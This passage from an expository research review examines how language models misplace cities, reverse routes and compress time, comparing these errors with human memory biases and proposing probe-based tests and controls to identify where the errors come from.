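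Some errors that look geographical come from confusing places that share a name. In one GPSBench question, GPT-4.1 had to pick the place furthest from the others. The answer was Rye in Australia, but the model took Rye to be the English town and chose a place in Russia. Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, asked LLaMA-13B, an early open model, to continue the words "Albany is near". Its answers clustered around Albany in New York and Albany in California. When the prompt named New York State, nearly all the answers were close to the correct Albany. Evaluators who leave out the state or country could easily mistake this confusion for a distorted map.

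### A map rebuilt from distances

Bhandari and colleagues also built a map without asking the model for any positions. They had LLaMA-13B estimate the distance between every two of 93 US cities and then used multidimensional scaling, the method that Louwerse and Zwaan had applied to newspaper text. For each city in turn, they laid out all 93 on a plane and rotated, shifted and scaled the layout until the other 92 were as close as possible to their true positions. They then measured how far the remaining city was from where it should be:

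| Distances used | Average error, whole country | Average error, within one region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True distances | 190 km | 57 km |
| The model's estimates | 347 km | 177 km |
| How often the model named one city as "near" the other | 751 km | 329 km |
| How often both names occur in one sentence of web text | 1,237 km | 426 km |
| Random | 1,440 km | 483 km |

The estimates correlated with the true distances at 0.92, so even a small model from 2023 could produce a reasonable map of the United States. This helps offset the scores on the Reno question. The comparison with web text is less informative than it looks, because raw counts mostly reflect the cities' size and fame. Unlike Louwerse and Zwaan, Bhandari and colleagues didn't compare the contexts in which the names occur.

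The rebuilt map also hides the errors that would be most useful here. Multidimensional scaling always produces a layout, even from distances that no map could contain. If a model put A 100 km from B, B 100 km from C, and A 300 km from C, the method would still produce a layout that approximates these distances. To look for proximity errors, one would have to check whether the model's individual estimates are larger for cities in different states than for equally distant cities in the same state.

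### Finding the way back

Routes also test whether a model can keep track of its position from one step to the next. In *TurnBack*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) generated 36,000 walking routes in 12 cities, gave models the directions for a route and asked for directions back to its start. A program then turned each answer into a path on a street map. On the easy routes, which averaged 925 metres and about five turns, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got within 20 metres of the start only 14.5% of the time. On the hard routes, every model did so less than 1% of the time.

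Written reasoning helped a little on the easy routes. OpenAI's o3, which is trained to reason before it answers, succeeded on 12.3% of them, compared with 6.3% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, succeeded on 9.4% of the easy routes, compared with 7.6% for DeepSeek's ordinary model, but it had no advantage on the hard ones (0.2% against 0.9%).

In about a fifth of the cases, the models merely swapped words such as "left" and "right" and reversed the order of the steps, which attaches each turn to the wrong stretch of road. Suppose the way out is to walk 100 metres, turn right and walk 200 metres, then turn left and walk 50 metres. The way back is to turn around, walk 50 metres, turn right and walk 200 metres, then turn left and walk 100 metres. Swapping the words and reversing the steps instead gives "turn right and walk 50 metres, turn left and walk 200 metres, walk 100 metres".

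Luo and colleagues blame the failures on a basic weakness in how language models handle space. That may be right, but the task is weak evidence about maps learned in training. The prompt included coordinates for every step, so one can reverse a route by carefully tracking the steps, without knowing anything about the city. Some of the failures may also come from the program that drew the paths, which the researchers admit is not fully accurate. An external map did help GPT-4o. Its success rate on 200 easy routes in Toronto rose from 6.4% to 43.7% when the researchers added an image of a street map to the prompt.

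The researchers also asked GPT-4o in which direction the end of a route lay from its start, a check that doesn't depend on the path-drawing program. They judged the answers by hand, and GPT-4o was wrong for 32% of easy routes and 85% of hard ones.

### What is known about newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the Heidelberg questions on models released in 2026, with or without written reasoning. The scores above for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 therefore show that language models have made errors of this kind, but not how often current ones do.

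The closest thing to a rerun is a small experiment in GPSBench with GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model that doesn't reason before answering. Truong and colleagues gave it the 22 questions from the companion study, first with only the city names and then with coordinates added. From names alone, it got seven of the ten hierarchical questions and two of the four alignment questions right. GPT-4 had been mostly right on the same number of each type. With coordinates, GPT-4.1 got all 14 of these questions right.

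GPT-4.1 scored zero on the eight proximity and rotation questions, with or without coordinates. Truong and colleagues attribute this to deeper limits in spatial reasoning, but I think a scoring fault is more likely. Four of the eight questions were easier ones, and GPT-4 had answered three of those correctly every time. With coordinates in the prompt, a model can tell whether Los Angeles or San Francisco is further west by comparing two numbers. GPT-4.1 scored 97.5% on the much harder task of computing compass bearings from coordinates.

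The benchmark's larger test of directions has a similar problem. Its 14 models had to say whether one city is north, south, east or west of another on the same continent, given only the names. They averaged 52%, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-5.1 scored 59% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87%. Most of the models that offer reasoning ran with it switched off or set low. But when the prompt supplied coordinates, GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on computing bearings and only 71% on choosing between the four directions. In one published example, the answer key lists "west" for a bearing of about 321 degrees, which is closer to north. Errors in the answer key must therefore account for some of the low scores.

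Small models still do badly on other tests. Abayomi-Alli et al. (2026), in *GeoBenchmark*, found that LLaMA-8B and Mistral-7B answered 52% to 63% of single geographic questions correctly but fewer than 35% of those about relations between three places. Both models also tended to favour particular answer options regardless of the question.

Questions like the one about Reno may now be easy for a large model that can write out its reasoning. It could recall both cities' coordinates, as GPT-4 could in 2023, and compare them, as GPT-4.1 did when the prompt included them. If so, hierarchical errors would remain mainly when a model answers immediately, and a new test should have models answer every question both immediately and after writing out their reasoning.

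## What an error pattern can and cannot prove

GPT-4 and most people make the same mistake about Reno. At least four sources could produce that mistake, and only one of them is a map of cities, so the shared mistake doesn't show that GPT-4 stores geography the way people do.

A model that says Reno is northeast of San Diego might be answering from word association. Writers use "San Diego" near "Pacific" and "west coast", and "Reno" near "Nevada" and "desert", which could make "northeast" the most likely answer. The model might instead recall each city's state and compare the states' positions, as Stevens and Coupe proposed that people do. It might have a noisy coordinate map that places Reno a few degrees too far east. Or it might repeat the error of writers who said or implied that Reno is east of San Diego.

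### What each source predicts

A single wrong answer fits all four sources, but they make different predictions about how a model's answers relate to one another:

| Test | Word association | Region labels with positions | Noisy coordinate map | Inherited errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction from A to B, then from B to A | Often not opposites | Opposites, even when wrong | Opposites, even when wrong | Opposites only if the text covers both |
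| Distance asked in both orders | Can differ, especially if one place is much better known | The same | The same | Differs where people's statements do |
| Triangle violations (A to C is longer than A to B plus B to C) | Common | Possible if distances within and between regions come from different information | None | Wherever the copied distances conflict |
| Agreement across question formats | Weak | Strong for relations between regions | Strong, with each city misplaced in the same way | Only for formats that resemble the mistaken text |
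| Dependence on how often places are mentioned together | Strong | Weak among pairs from the same two regions | Weak | Depends on how often the mistake itself appears |

These are predictions for simple versions of each source. A real model may combine several sources or use different ones for different questions. Any model that picks its words partly at random will sometimes contradict itself, so researchers would need to compare its contradictions with how much its answers vary when they repeat the same question.

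Even a perfect globe could fail a test that expects the direction from A to B to be the opposite of the direction from B to A. The great-circle route from Portland to Toronto starts towards the northeast, but the route back starts towards the northwest rather than the southwest. The questions should therefore specify a constant compass heading. A preference for certain words can also look like a faulty map. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2024), one model answered "north" 138 times when the correct answer was "south", and made the opposite mistake only ten times. Such a model would fail many reversal tests even if its map were accurate. If both questions are in the same conversation, a model could pass by swapping the direction words in its first answer, as Luo and colleagues found models doing with routes. Researchers should therefore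 ask them in separate conversations.

The distance between two places on a map is the same in both directions, but an association can be stronger in one direction than the other. Suppose that 1,000 passages mention Reno, 10,000 mention Las Vegas and 200 mention both (these numbers are made up). Then 20% of the passages about Reno mention Las Vegas, but only 2% of those about Las Vegas mention Reno. *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?* (2020) measures such imbalances as log[P(b|a)/P(a|b)], which is log 10, or 2.3, if a is Reno and b is Las Vegas. The cosine of two static vectors is the same in both orders, so it hides this imbalance. Order effects would therefore count against a simple comparison of static vectors as well as against a map. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) points out that cosines, like map distances, also obey a version of the triangle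 rule.

People do show order effects in a related task, judging similarity. They rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated this experiment with 21 pairs of countries and eight models, in 96 combinations of model, wording and randomness setting. They looked for a significant effect in the same direction as in people that disappeared when one prompt contained both orders, and found it in only nine combinations. About five of the 96 would pass a 5% significance test by chance, so this is weak evidence that the models share the human bias. The models also rated similarity rather than distance, and a map does not predict how similar two countries seem.

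A model can violate the triangle inequality even if its region labels are accurate. The centres of California and Nevada are about 340 km apart. Suppose a model gives that distance between any city in California and any city in Nevada, but gives the true distance between cities in the same state. It would put San Diego and Crescent City, in the far north of California, about 1,180 km from each other but each only 340 km from Reno. The route through Reno would then be 680 km, which is shorter than the straight line between the two cities. If the model read every distance from the same coordinate map, it could not produce this violation, however inaccurate the map was.

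If a model uses a coordinate map, its answers to every kind of question should also misplace a city in the same way. Researchers testing this would need to allow for the effects of wording. When Bhandari and colleagues gave LLaMA-13B three examples and asked for the "geo-coordinates" of cities, its average error was 1,069 km, compared with 1,634 km when they asked for the "latitude and longitude". The model gave coordinates for 99% of the cities in both cases, so the difference doesn't come from skipping hard ones.

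### Why human-like errors are ambiguous

Matching human errors is weak evidence for a human-like map because models learn from text written by people who make those errors. Fulman and colleagues suggest three ways this could happen. Writers may state mistakes outright. They may simplify, for example by describing the United States as south of Canada. Or a model may rely on an association, such as placing a "west coast" city further west than any inland one. Fulman and colleagues concede that their approach may not be able to "pinpoint the source of these biases". They also assume that language models have no mental maps, so their results can't be evidence that models lack them.

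Simple copying doesn't fit all of the results. GPT-3.5 usually got the Reno question right but never the one about Memphis and Milwaukee, while Gemini 1.0 Pro never got Reno right but got Milwaukee right seven times out of ten. If both errors were common in web text, models trained on large amounts of it should share them, though differences in training could explain some of the mismatch. The Reno question is also a poor test of copying because psychology textbooks use it as an example and give the correct answer, which a model could have memorized.

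Human-like errors can also come from the probe. Suppose a probe is well calibrated within each state, so that cities it places two degrees east of the state's centre are, on average, two degrees east of it. Let r be the correlation between predicted and true positions within the state. Calibration implies that the spread of the predictions is r times the spread of the true positions. A city at distance y from the centre will then appear, on average, at distance r²y. This is the same pull towards the centre as in Huttenlocher and colleagues' formula for human memory, with k = 1 − r².

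In that formula, Reno moves east of San Diego once k exceeds 0.47, which means r is below 0.73. Any calibrated probe with a lower within-state correlation will therefore tend to make the classic human mistake, whatever the model answers. A correlation that low would not be extreme, since the highest within-country correlation in *World Properties without World Models* was 0.55, although correlations within states could differ. A probe on static embeddings should pull cities in even more strongly, because those vectors contain almost no information about position within a country.

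Researchers who compare people and models on other tasks face the same problem. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios. In one example, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where Chicago is now. The answer is still north, but both people and models did worse when the object was a painting instead of a distant city. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the scores of one model, Gemma-4-12b.

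Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause inside the models. They sorted attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by whether they responded more to the relation, such as "north of" as opposed to "south of", or to incidental content, such as "painting" as opposed to "mountain". Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the match with people's errors much more than switching off the relation-sensitive heads. The models had abstract information about the relations, but it contributed little to the human-like pattern of errors.

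The researchers conclude that people also reason largely by matching patterns. The evidence for this half of the claim is weaker, because attention heads can be switched off only in models, and models trained on human writing could acquire similar errors in a different way. But the models probably didn't copy these errors from written statements. Fewer than 1% of people recognised that a stew on the table gets colder when someone turns on the stove, whereas 79% got the same question right about coffee. Hardly anyone writes that a stew on a table heats up, so a model is more likely to have learned to associate stews with stoves than to have learned a false statement. More accurate models also matched people less closely. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%, compared with 71% for people, because they avoided many of the mistakes people made.

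How closely models appear to resemble people also depends on how finely researchers classify errors. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), when a model with 500 million weights made a mistake, it picked the wrong option students chose most often 51.6% of the time. For a model with 72 billion weights, the figure was 59.3%. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. But the students' most common wrong choice may be the most plausible wrong answer, which almost any system that knows a little about the subject would tend to pick.

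In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), models often failed on the same trials as people but in different ways. When models misremembered a string of digits, 87% of their answers in one condition still had the right length, compared with 55% for people. The models typically got one or two digits wrong in the middle of an otherwise correct string, which people rarely do. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted errors on grid puzzles into seven categories and found similar profiles for people and models, though order effects were weaker and less consistent in the models. For geography, high error rates on the same pairs of cities would be only a coarse match between people and models. A better test would be whether they misplace each city in the same direction and by similar amounts.

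### Controls that separate the sources

Researchers could give a model a prompt with an invented map like Stevens and Coupe's, listing the coordinates of made-up towns and the province each belongs to. Suppose Alva is 4 km east of a reference point and Brin is 5 km east of it. One version puts Alva in the western province, and a second puts it in the eastern one without changing any coordinates. Nobody has written about these towns, so inherited errors and associations with their names can't favour either answer. If the model says that Alva is east of Brin more often in the second version, the province must have influenced its answer. The model would have to answer immediately, because written reasoning would let it compare 4 with 5.

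Testing a model with a map in its prompt would show how it handles that map, which may differ from how it uses geography learned in training. To test its use of learned geography, researchers could train models on text about invented places and vary the boundaries described in that text. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* already provides much of the setup, with a simulated map and placeholder names.

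To test for word association, researchers could compare pairs of cities that writers mention together equally often. They would match each pair whose regions suggest the wrong answer with a pair whose regions suggest the right one, keeping distance and angle similar. If the misleading pairs still caused more errors, differences in how often the cities are mentioned together could not be the reason.

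Bhandari and colleagues provide some evidence on how much co-mention matters, from their counts of city pairs in web sentences. How often LLaMA-13B named one city as near another had a rank correlation of −0.33 with distance and 0.24 with co-mention, and co-mention itself had a correlation of −0.20 with distance. From these figures, one can calculate the correlation between the model's choices and distance with co-mention held constant:

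(−0.33 + 0.24 × 0.20) / √((1 − 0.24²)(1 − 0.20²)) = −0.30

So these counts explain little of the model's tendency to name nearby cities. When the prompt uses "and" instead of "is near", the same calculation gives only −0.07. But counts within single sentences miss most of what a model can learn from context, including which words tend to follow "near", so Bhandari and colleagues' conclusion that the model has genuine geospatial awareness is too strong.

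Asking a model the same question in several languages would help identify inherited errors. Suppose writers in one language often describe Europe as level with the United States, and writers in another rarely do. An inherited error should then appear mainly in the first language, while an error from a map that the model uses for both languages should appear in both. But models are inconsistent across languages even on ordinary facts. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) reports that models often rely on memorised facts tied to one language. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) found similar inconsistency in four more recent models, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 4 Maverick. Errors that vary by language are therefore evidence of inheritance only if they follow differences in how people writing in each language describe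 the places.

Researchers could also repeat the error analysis on static embeddings. If a probe on static vectors misplaces the same cities in the same directions as a probe on the model's activations, word association is enough to explain the pattern. Some overlap is likely. *World Properties without World Models* removed from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a linear map could predict from static vectors. This removed a third or less of the variation in the activations, but R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions made almost no difference. However, the study compared the probes' accuracy and did not check whether they made the same mistakes.

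### Comparing decoded errors with answered ones

None of these controls connects a model's answers to the positions that a probe decodes. Error agreement does this by measuring whether the two go wrong in the same way. For each place, let d be the error in the decoded position, a the error in the position implied by the model's answers, and s the error in the position decoded from static embeddings. For simplicity, take longitude only, with positive errors meaning too far east. Subtract each region's average from all three, so that one misplaced region doesn't count as hundreds of agreeing towns. Error agreement is then the correlation between d and a with s held constant:

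(r_da − r_ds r_as) / √((1 − r_ds²)(1 − r_as²))

Here r_da is the correlation between d and a, and likewise for the other pairs. One can calculate the same figure for latitude.

Researchers should estimate the model's position for a town from its answers to many questions about directions and distances, because asking for coordinates may only retrieve a memorised pair of numbers. They could ask for the town's direction and distance from a dozen well-known cities and find the point that best fits the answers.

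Holding the errors of static embeddings constant matters because both the probe and the model's answers may pull places towards the middle of their region. Both will then put the westernmost town too far east and the easternmost too far west, so their errors will correlate even if the answers don't depend on the decoded positions. Subtracting the region's average error does not remove this pull. Holding the static embeddings' errors constant removes most of its effect, because a probe on static embeddings puts nearly every town close to the centre of its region. Where that probe places towns more accurately, researchers should also hold constant how far each town really lies from the centre.

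Here is an invented example with five towns in one region, listed from west to east. Models X and Y have the same decoded errors but give different answers. The numbers are errors in degrees after subtracting the regional averages:

| Town | Static embeddings | Decoded (both models) | X's answers | Y's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ashby | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Brill | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
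| Corran | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Denby | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Elding | −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

The decoded errors have a correlation of 0.93 with X's answers and 0.64 with Y's, so both models appear to answer from the decoded positions. In this example, the best prediction of each of the other columns from the static errors happens to be half the static error. Subtracting that half leaves the part that the static errors can't explain:

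| Town | Decoded | X's answers | Y's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ashby | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Brill | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Corran | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Denby | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Elding | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

For X, the products of each town's decoded and answered values add up to 2.0. The squares add up to 2.5 and 2.16, so error agreement is 2.0/√(2.5 × 2.16), or 0.86. For Y, the products add up to zero, so error agreement is zero. Y's answers resembled the decoded positions only because both placed towns too close to the centre. With five towns, even X's result would arise by chance about one time in seven, so a real test would need hundreds of places.

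### What high, low and zero values would mean

A high value would mean that the probe's mistakes about individual towns predict the model's mistakes about them, beyond what regional averages and static associations explain. This would be good evidence that the decoded positions and the answers share a source, but only if the probe is trained on true positions. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that separate probes can read both the correct result and the model's own output from the same activations. A probe trained on the model's answers would therefore agree with them almost by design.

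Arithmetic has the clearest examples of errors that match an internal structure. When a model gets a sum such as 833 wrong, it is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) took this as a sign that models store numbers digit by digit, since a noisy number line would mostly produce near misses. Its probes read individual digits accurately but struggled to recover the exact number. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) assumes that models usually add single digits correctly, so a digit that is one too low suggests that the model lost a carry. In geography, the equivalent would be a mistake we would expect from one source but not from the others.

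A low correlation is harder to interpret, because noise weakens any correlation. Suppose half the variation in decoded errors comes from which places were in the probe's training set, and a fifth of the variation in answered errors comes from the wording of the questions. Even if the model always answered from the decoded positions, the highest expected correlation would be √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.63. Researchers can estimate this ceiling by training the probe on different samples of places and rewording the questions. A correlation of 0.5 would be strong evidence if the ceiling were 0.63, but weaker evidence if it were 0.95.

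A value near zero despite a high ceiling would suggest that the mistakes in the answers arise somewhere other than the map. *RepProbe* (2026) describes such a case in models that count repeated actions in videos. A linear probe on the final internal state recovered the count much more accurately than the model's own answer, by an average of 1.42 repetitions for one model. The answers clustered on a small set of numbers. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe could read the correct value on 73.9% of the trials that a model had answered wrongly, 37 times the rate expected by chance. If geography works like this, a model could contain a good map and still give answers whose errors are unrelated to it. Zero agreement would therefore not show that the map is missing, or even that it plays no part in the correct answers.

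### How a shared source could produce agreement

Even a high correlation would not prove that the model answers from the decoded positions. The simplest alternative explanation is that some names belong to two places. If a model mistakes Perth in Scotland for Perth in Australia, the probe and the answers will both be wrong by thousands of kilometres in the same direction. A few such cases could dominate the correlation. Researchers can reduce the problem by naming the country and using rank correlations, which limit the influence of extreme values.

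Errors in the training text could also affect the activations and the answers separately. Suppose many travel articles describe an inland town as coastal. Training might move the town's activation towards those of coastal towns and also teach the model to answer "on the coast", without the answer depending on the decoded position. Associations that static vectors don't capture could have the same effect. So could labels for regions smaller than those whose averages the researcher subtracted, such as counties within a state.

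*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows that decoded errors can agree where no causal link is possible. The study compared pairs of models on the same true or false claims, using 15 models and five datasets. Their errors on false claims had an average correlation of 0.25 when the models answered in words, and 0.28 when probes judged the claims from each model's activations. One model's activations can't influence another's, so the agreement must come from something the models or their probes have in common, such as similar training text or the claims themselves. A common source could also explain why errors decoded from a single model's activations match the errors in its answers. To find out whether the answers depend on the decoded position, a researcher would have to change that position and see whether the answers change accordingly.

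### What researchers have not yet run

No published study seems to have calculated error agreement for places. Radouane and colleagues divide earlier work on geography in language models into tests of recall and tests of internal representations. The design described here requires both kinds of test on the same places.

The nearest results come from other subjects and use coarser measures. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that probes recovered the correct result of an arithmetic problem more often when Llama 3.2 3B answered it correctly than when it answered wrongly. That links the probe to the answer on individual problems, but it doesn't show whether their errors go in the same direction. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found that models whose probes do better also compare numbers more accurately, but this could be because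 some models are better overall. In *Theory of Space* (2026), models explored a scene and then stated a map of it, and those with more accurate maps did better on later questions. The models wrote these maps as output, so the result compares two kinds of answer.

The controls also appear incomplete. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tests spatial reasoning in several languages with computer-generated scenes, which avoids inherited errors about real places. But there appears to be no published experiment that moves the boundaries on an invented map while keeping the towns fixed, or that compares error rates for pairs of cities matched by how often they are mentioned together. Nor does anyone seem to have compared the mistakes of static embeddings with those of a language model, place by place.

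Most of the material for a first test on Llama-2-7B already exists. Gurnee and Tegmark released their list of places, and *World Properties without World Models* decoded the positions of those places from both the model's activations and static vectors. The test still needs a large set of the model's answers about the directions and distances between those places.

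## Errors in how models place events in time

People misdate events systematically, just as they misplace cities. In *Memory for time*, Janssen, Chessa and Murre found that people date recent news events slightly too early (backward telescoping) and remote ones much too late (forward telescoping).

Rubin and Baddeley (1989), in *Telescoping is not time compression*, explained forward telescoping without assuming that people remember the past on a shrunken scale. They asked psychologists to date talks held over two years. The size of the errors grew by 0.4 days for every extra day since the talk, and the psychologists tended to misdate talks towards the middle of the two years. When people list what happened in the past five months, they also include some older events, dating them too recently. There are no future events they could mistakenly include to balance these errors.

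In a 1990 study, Huttenlocher and colleagues traced forward telescoping partly to rounding. When people say how many days ago something happened, they favour answers such as 14, 21, 30 and 60. If they choose the nearest of these, "30 days" covers 25.5 to 45 days, and most of that range is more than 30 days ago. People also assume an upper limit on how old the event can be, which cuts off their largest overestimates.

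People may also date events too close to the boundaries of remembered periods. Kurbat, Shevell and Rips (1998) report in *A year's memories* that students asked about the past year recall more events from the beginnings and ends of school terms. The students may have shifted the dates of events towards these boundaries, or they may remember first and last days better.

People usually date older events less precisely. *Lost time* (2023) found that their average error in naming an event's year was 1.21 years for events from 2017 and 0.71 for those from 2020. But the error was 1.15 years for events from 2021, during the pandemic.

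How much people remember about an event also affects when they think it happened. In *Temporal Judgments About Natural Events*, Brown, Rips and Shevell (1982) asked students to rate how recent various events were, from 0 to 9. A DC-10 airliner had crashed in Chicago in May 1979 and another in Antarctica that November. The students rated the better-known Chicago crash as more recent, with an average of 7.1 against 5.5 for the Antarctic one. In a second experiment, which covered 40 news events and took place within a week of the last one, recency ratings correlated at 0.80 with the number of facts other people recalled about each event, and at only 0.18 with its true date.

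### Years on a logarithmic scale

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, looked for a similar distortion in 12 language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, which gave a million ratings per model. They then tested whether the ratings followed the Weber–Fechner law, which holds that a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Here the stimulus is a year's distance from a reference year R, which they set at 2025. For two years i and j on the same side of R, the predicted distance is

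d(i, j) = |ln|R − i| − ln|R − j||

and for years on opposite sides, the two logarithms are added instead. They compared this with the plain logarithmic distance |ln i − ln j| and with the number of digits one must edit to turn one year into the other. Here are three examples:

| Years | Gap | Plain logarithm | Logarithm centred on 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 and 2020 | 5 years | 0.0025 | 0.69 |
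| 1820 and 1825 | 5 years | 0.0027 | 0.025 |
| 1825 and 1925 | 100 years | 0.053 | 0.69 |

On the centred scale, five years near the present count as much as a century further back, because in both cases the earlier year is twice as far from 2025 as the later one. The plain logarithm is close to an ordinary timeline over this range, so five-year gaps have nearly the same length wherever they fall.

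The centred formula fitted best for six of the 12 models, with R² up to 0.63. For the two smallest Llama models, none of the formulas explained anything. As a control, the researchers replaced "year" with "number" in the prompt, and the plain logarithm then fitted best for nine models. GPT-4o was an exception, as its ratings of numbers followed the formula centred on 2025 more closely (0.65) than its ratings of years did (0.54). Its fit to that formula therefore can't reflect only a sense of the present.

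Setting the reference point R at 2025 also assumes part of the conclusion, so Li, Yao and colleagues looked for the point where each model rated neighbouring years as least similar. Five models had a fairly clear low point: 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 and 2020 for two Qwen2.5 models, and 2024 for GPT-4o. This is better evidence for a reference point near the present, although the researchers warn that other properties of the numbers influence these estimates.

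They then searched the ten open models for neurons that responded much more strongly to a number labelled "Year" than to the same number labelled "Number". Between 0.67% and 1.71% of the neurons qualified. In the larger models, the average activity of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest for years near the present and rose for years further into the past or future. For past years, a logarithmic curve fitted the activity in layer 71 of Qwen2.5-72B with an R² of 0.756, the best fit of any layer in that model.

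That figure doesn't show that the curve is logarithmic. If the neurons' activity rose by the same amount for every year from 2024 back to 1525, fitting a logarithm to that straight line would still give an R² of about 0.77. The neurons do seem to track distance from the present, but determining the shape of the curve would require comparing the logarithm with a straight line and other curves.

### Is it perception or the amount of text?

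Text probably contains much more about 2020 than about 1820, and this alone could produce a logarithmic scale, even if the model has nothing resembling human perception. Suppose a year is mentioned c/t times, where t is its distance from the present and c is a constant. Suppose also that the distance a model puts between two years is proportional to the total mentions of the years between them. Summing c/t from t₁ to t₂ gives approximately c ln(t₂/t₁), which matches the centred formula.

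The models rated future years as more similar to one another than past years, which fits this explanation if text has little to distinguish 2310 from 2340. Li, Yao and colleagues also found the compression in three embedding models, and the centred formula fitted best for two of them. They conclude that the training text has this structure and contributes to the effect. But embedding models are trained networks too, so counting years in the text would be a more direct test.

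The two explanations partly overlap, because people also hear more about recent years. The students in Brown and colleagues' study judged an event's age partly by how much they knew about it. As with Reno, a model can make a human-like error without a human-like mechanism. *The Other Mind* compares the models with a law from psychology, not with people's ratings of the same years.

A simple control would use years that are mentioned more often than some later years. For example, writers presumably mention 1945 more than 1955. If the amount of text drives the ratings, a model should rate 1944 and 1945 as less similar than 1954 and 1955. If the model's scale is centred on the present, it should rate them as more similar. Researchers with access to the training text could also hold the number of mentions constant across all pairs of years.

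A more decisive control would train small models on text that runs to 2025 but mentions years around 1900 most often. Frequency explains the compression if the models then distinguish years best around 1900, but not if they still do so near 2025. The "number" control can't test this because it changes the prompt, not the training text.

### From tomorrow to five hundred years

Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied how language models represent how far in the future an event is, rather than which year a sentence mentions. They first trained a probe to separate sentences with short time horizons from those with long ones. They then gave seven open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, new sentences such as "The family is eagerly waiting for their child to be born tomorrow", each in ten versions that differed only in the time phrase, from "tomorrow" to "in five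 hundred years". They averaged the activations for each phrase and measured how far along the probe's direction each average lay.

The positions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of days, with an average R² between 0.905 and 0.954 depending on the model. On such a scale, the six days between one day and one week span a larger distance (ln 7, or 1.9) than the 146,000 days between 100 years and 500 years (ln 5, or 1.6).

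To compare this curve with others, Gupta and Shenk used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. They treated a difference of more than 6 points as decisive. Positive numbers here favour the logarithm:

| Alternative | What it assumes | AIC difference, range over models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank | Ten equal steps, whatever the durations | +2.6 to +4.8 |
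| Power law | Position depends on days raised to some power | about +2.0 |
| Two straight segments | The logarithmic slope changes at some point | −10.7 to −19.6 |
| S-curve in the logarithm | The scale flattens at both ends | −7.9 to −13.0 |

The logarithm doesn't fit clearly better than rank or the power law by the paper's own threshold. The ten durations grow by roughly constant ratios, so their logarithms are almost evenly spaced. The squared correlation between rank and the logarithm of the days is 0.99, so the two are very hard to tell apart. A better test would include several closely spaced durations, such as 50, 55 and 60 years, which are each a full step apart in rank but much closer together on a logarithmic scale.

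A power law approaches a logarithm as its exponent approaches zero, and the fitted exponents did approach zero. The power law is therefore not really a separate alternative to the logarithm, and the 2-point difference between them is the penalty for its one extra parameter.

The two more flexible curves fit decisively better than the logarithm. Gupta and Shenk regard them as refinements that capture a flattening at horizons of several centuries. But the curves were fitted to only ten points, and a correction for small samples would remove much of their advantage. The safest conclusion is that the models put these phrases in order, with spacing that doesn't grow in proportion to the number of days.

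Each duration also has only one phrase, so the positions may partly reflect what else people write around "in a decade" or "in a century". A good fit also doesn't show that a model can use the scale. Pythia-12B had an R² of 0.905, but when asked whether a sentence with an explicit time phrase had a short or long horizon, it was right only 62.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Knowing the dates but not the order

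A model that can date two events has all the information it needs to put them in order. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) tested both abilities in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, using events from Wikipedia's pages for the years 1750 to 2023. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 gave the right year for 77% of events. When asked which of two events came first, it was right for 57% of pairs one year apart, 70% of pairs ten years apart and 87% of pairs a century apart.

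This is worse than GPT-4 would have done by comparing the dates it could state, so it evidently didn't make full use of them. Suppose it had recalled both years, compared them, and guessed whenever at least one was wrong. If its errors on the two events were independent, it would have correctly ordered 0.77² + (1 − 0.77²)/2, or about 80%, of the pairs a year apart. For events a century apart, even an error of several decades would usually not change the order. The improvement with distance is what one would expect from an imprecise timeline, and probes of Llama-2-7B had similarly separated centuries much better than years within them.

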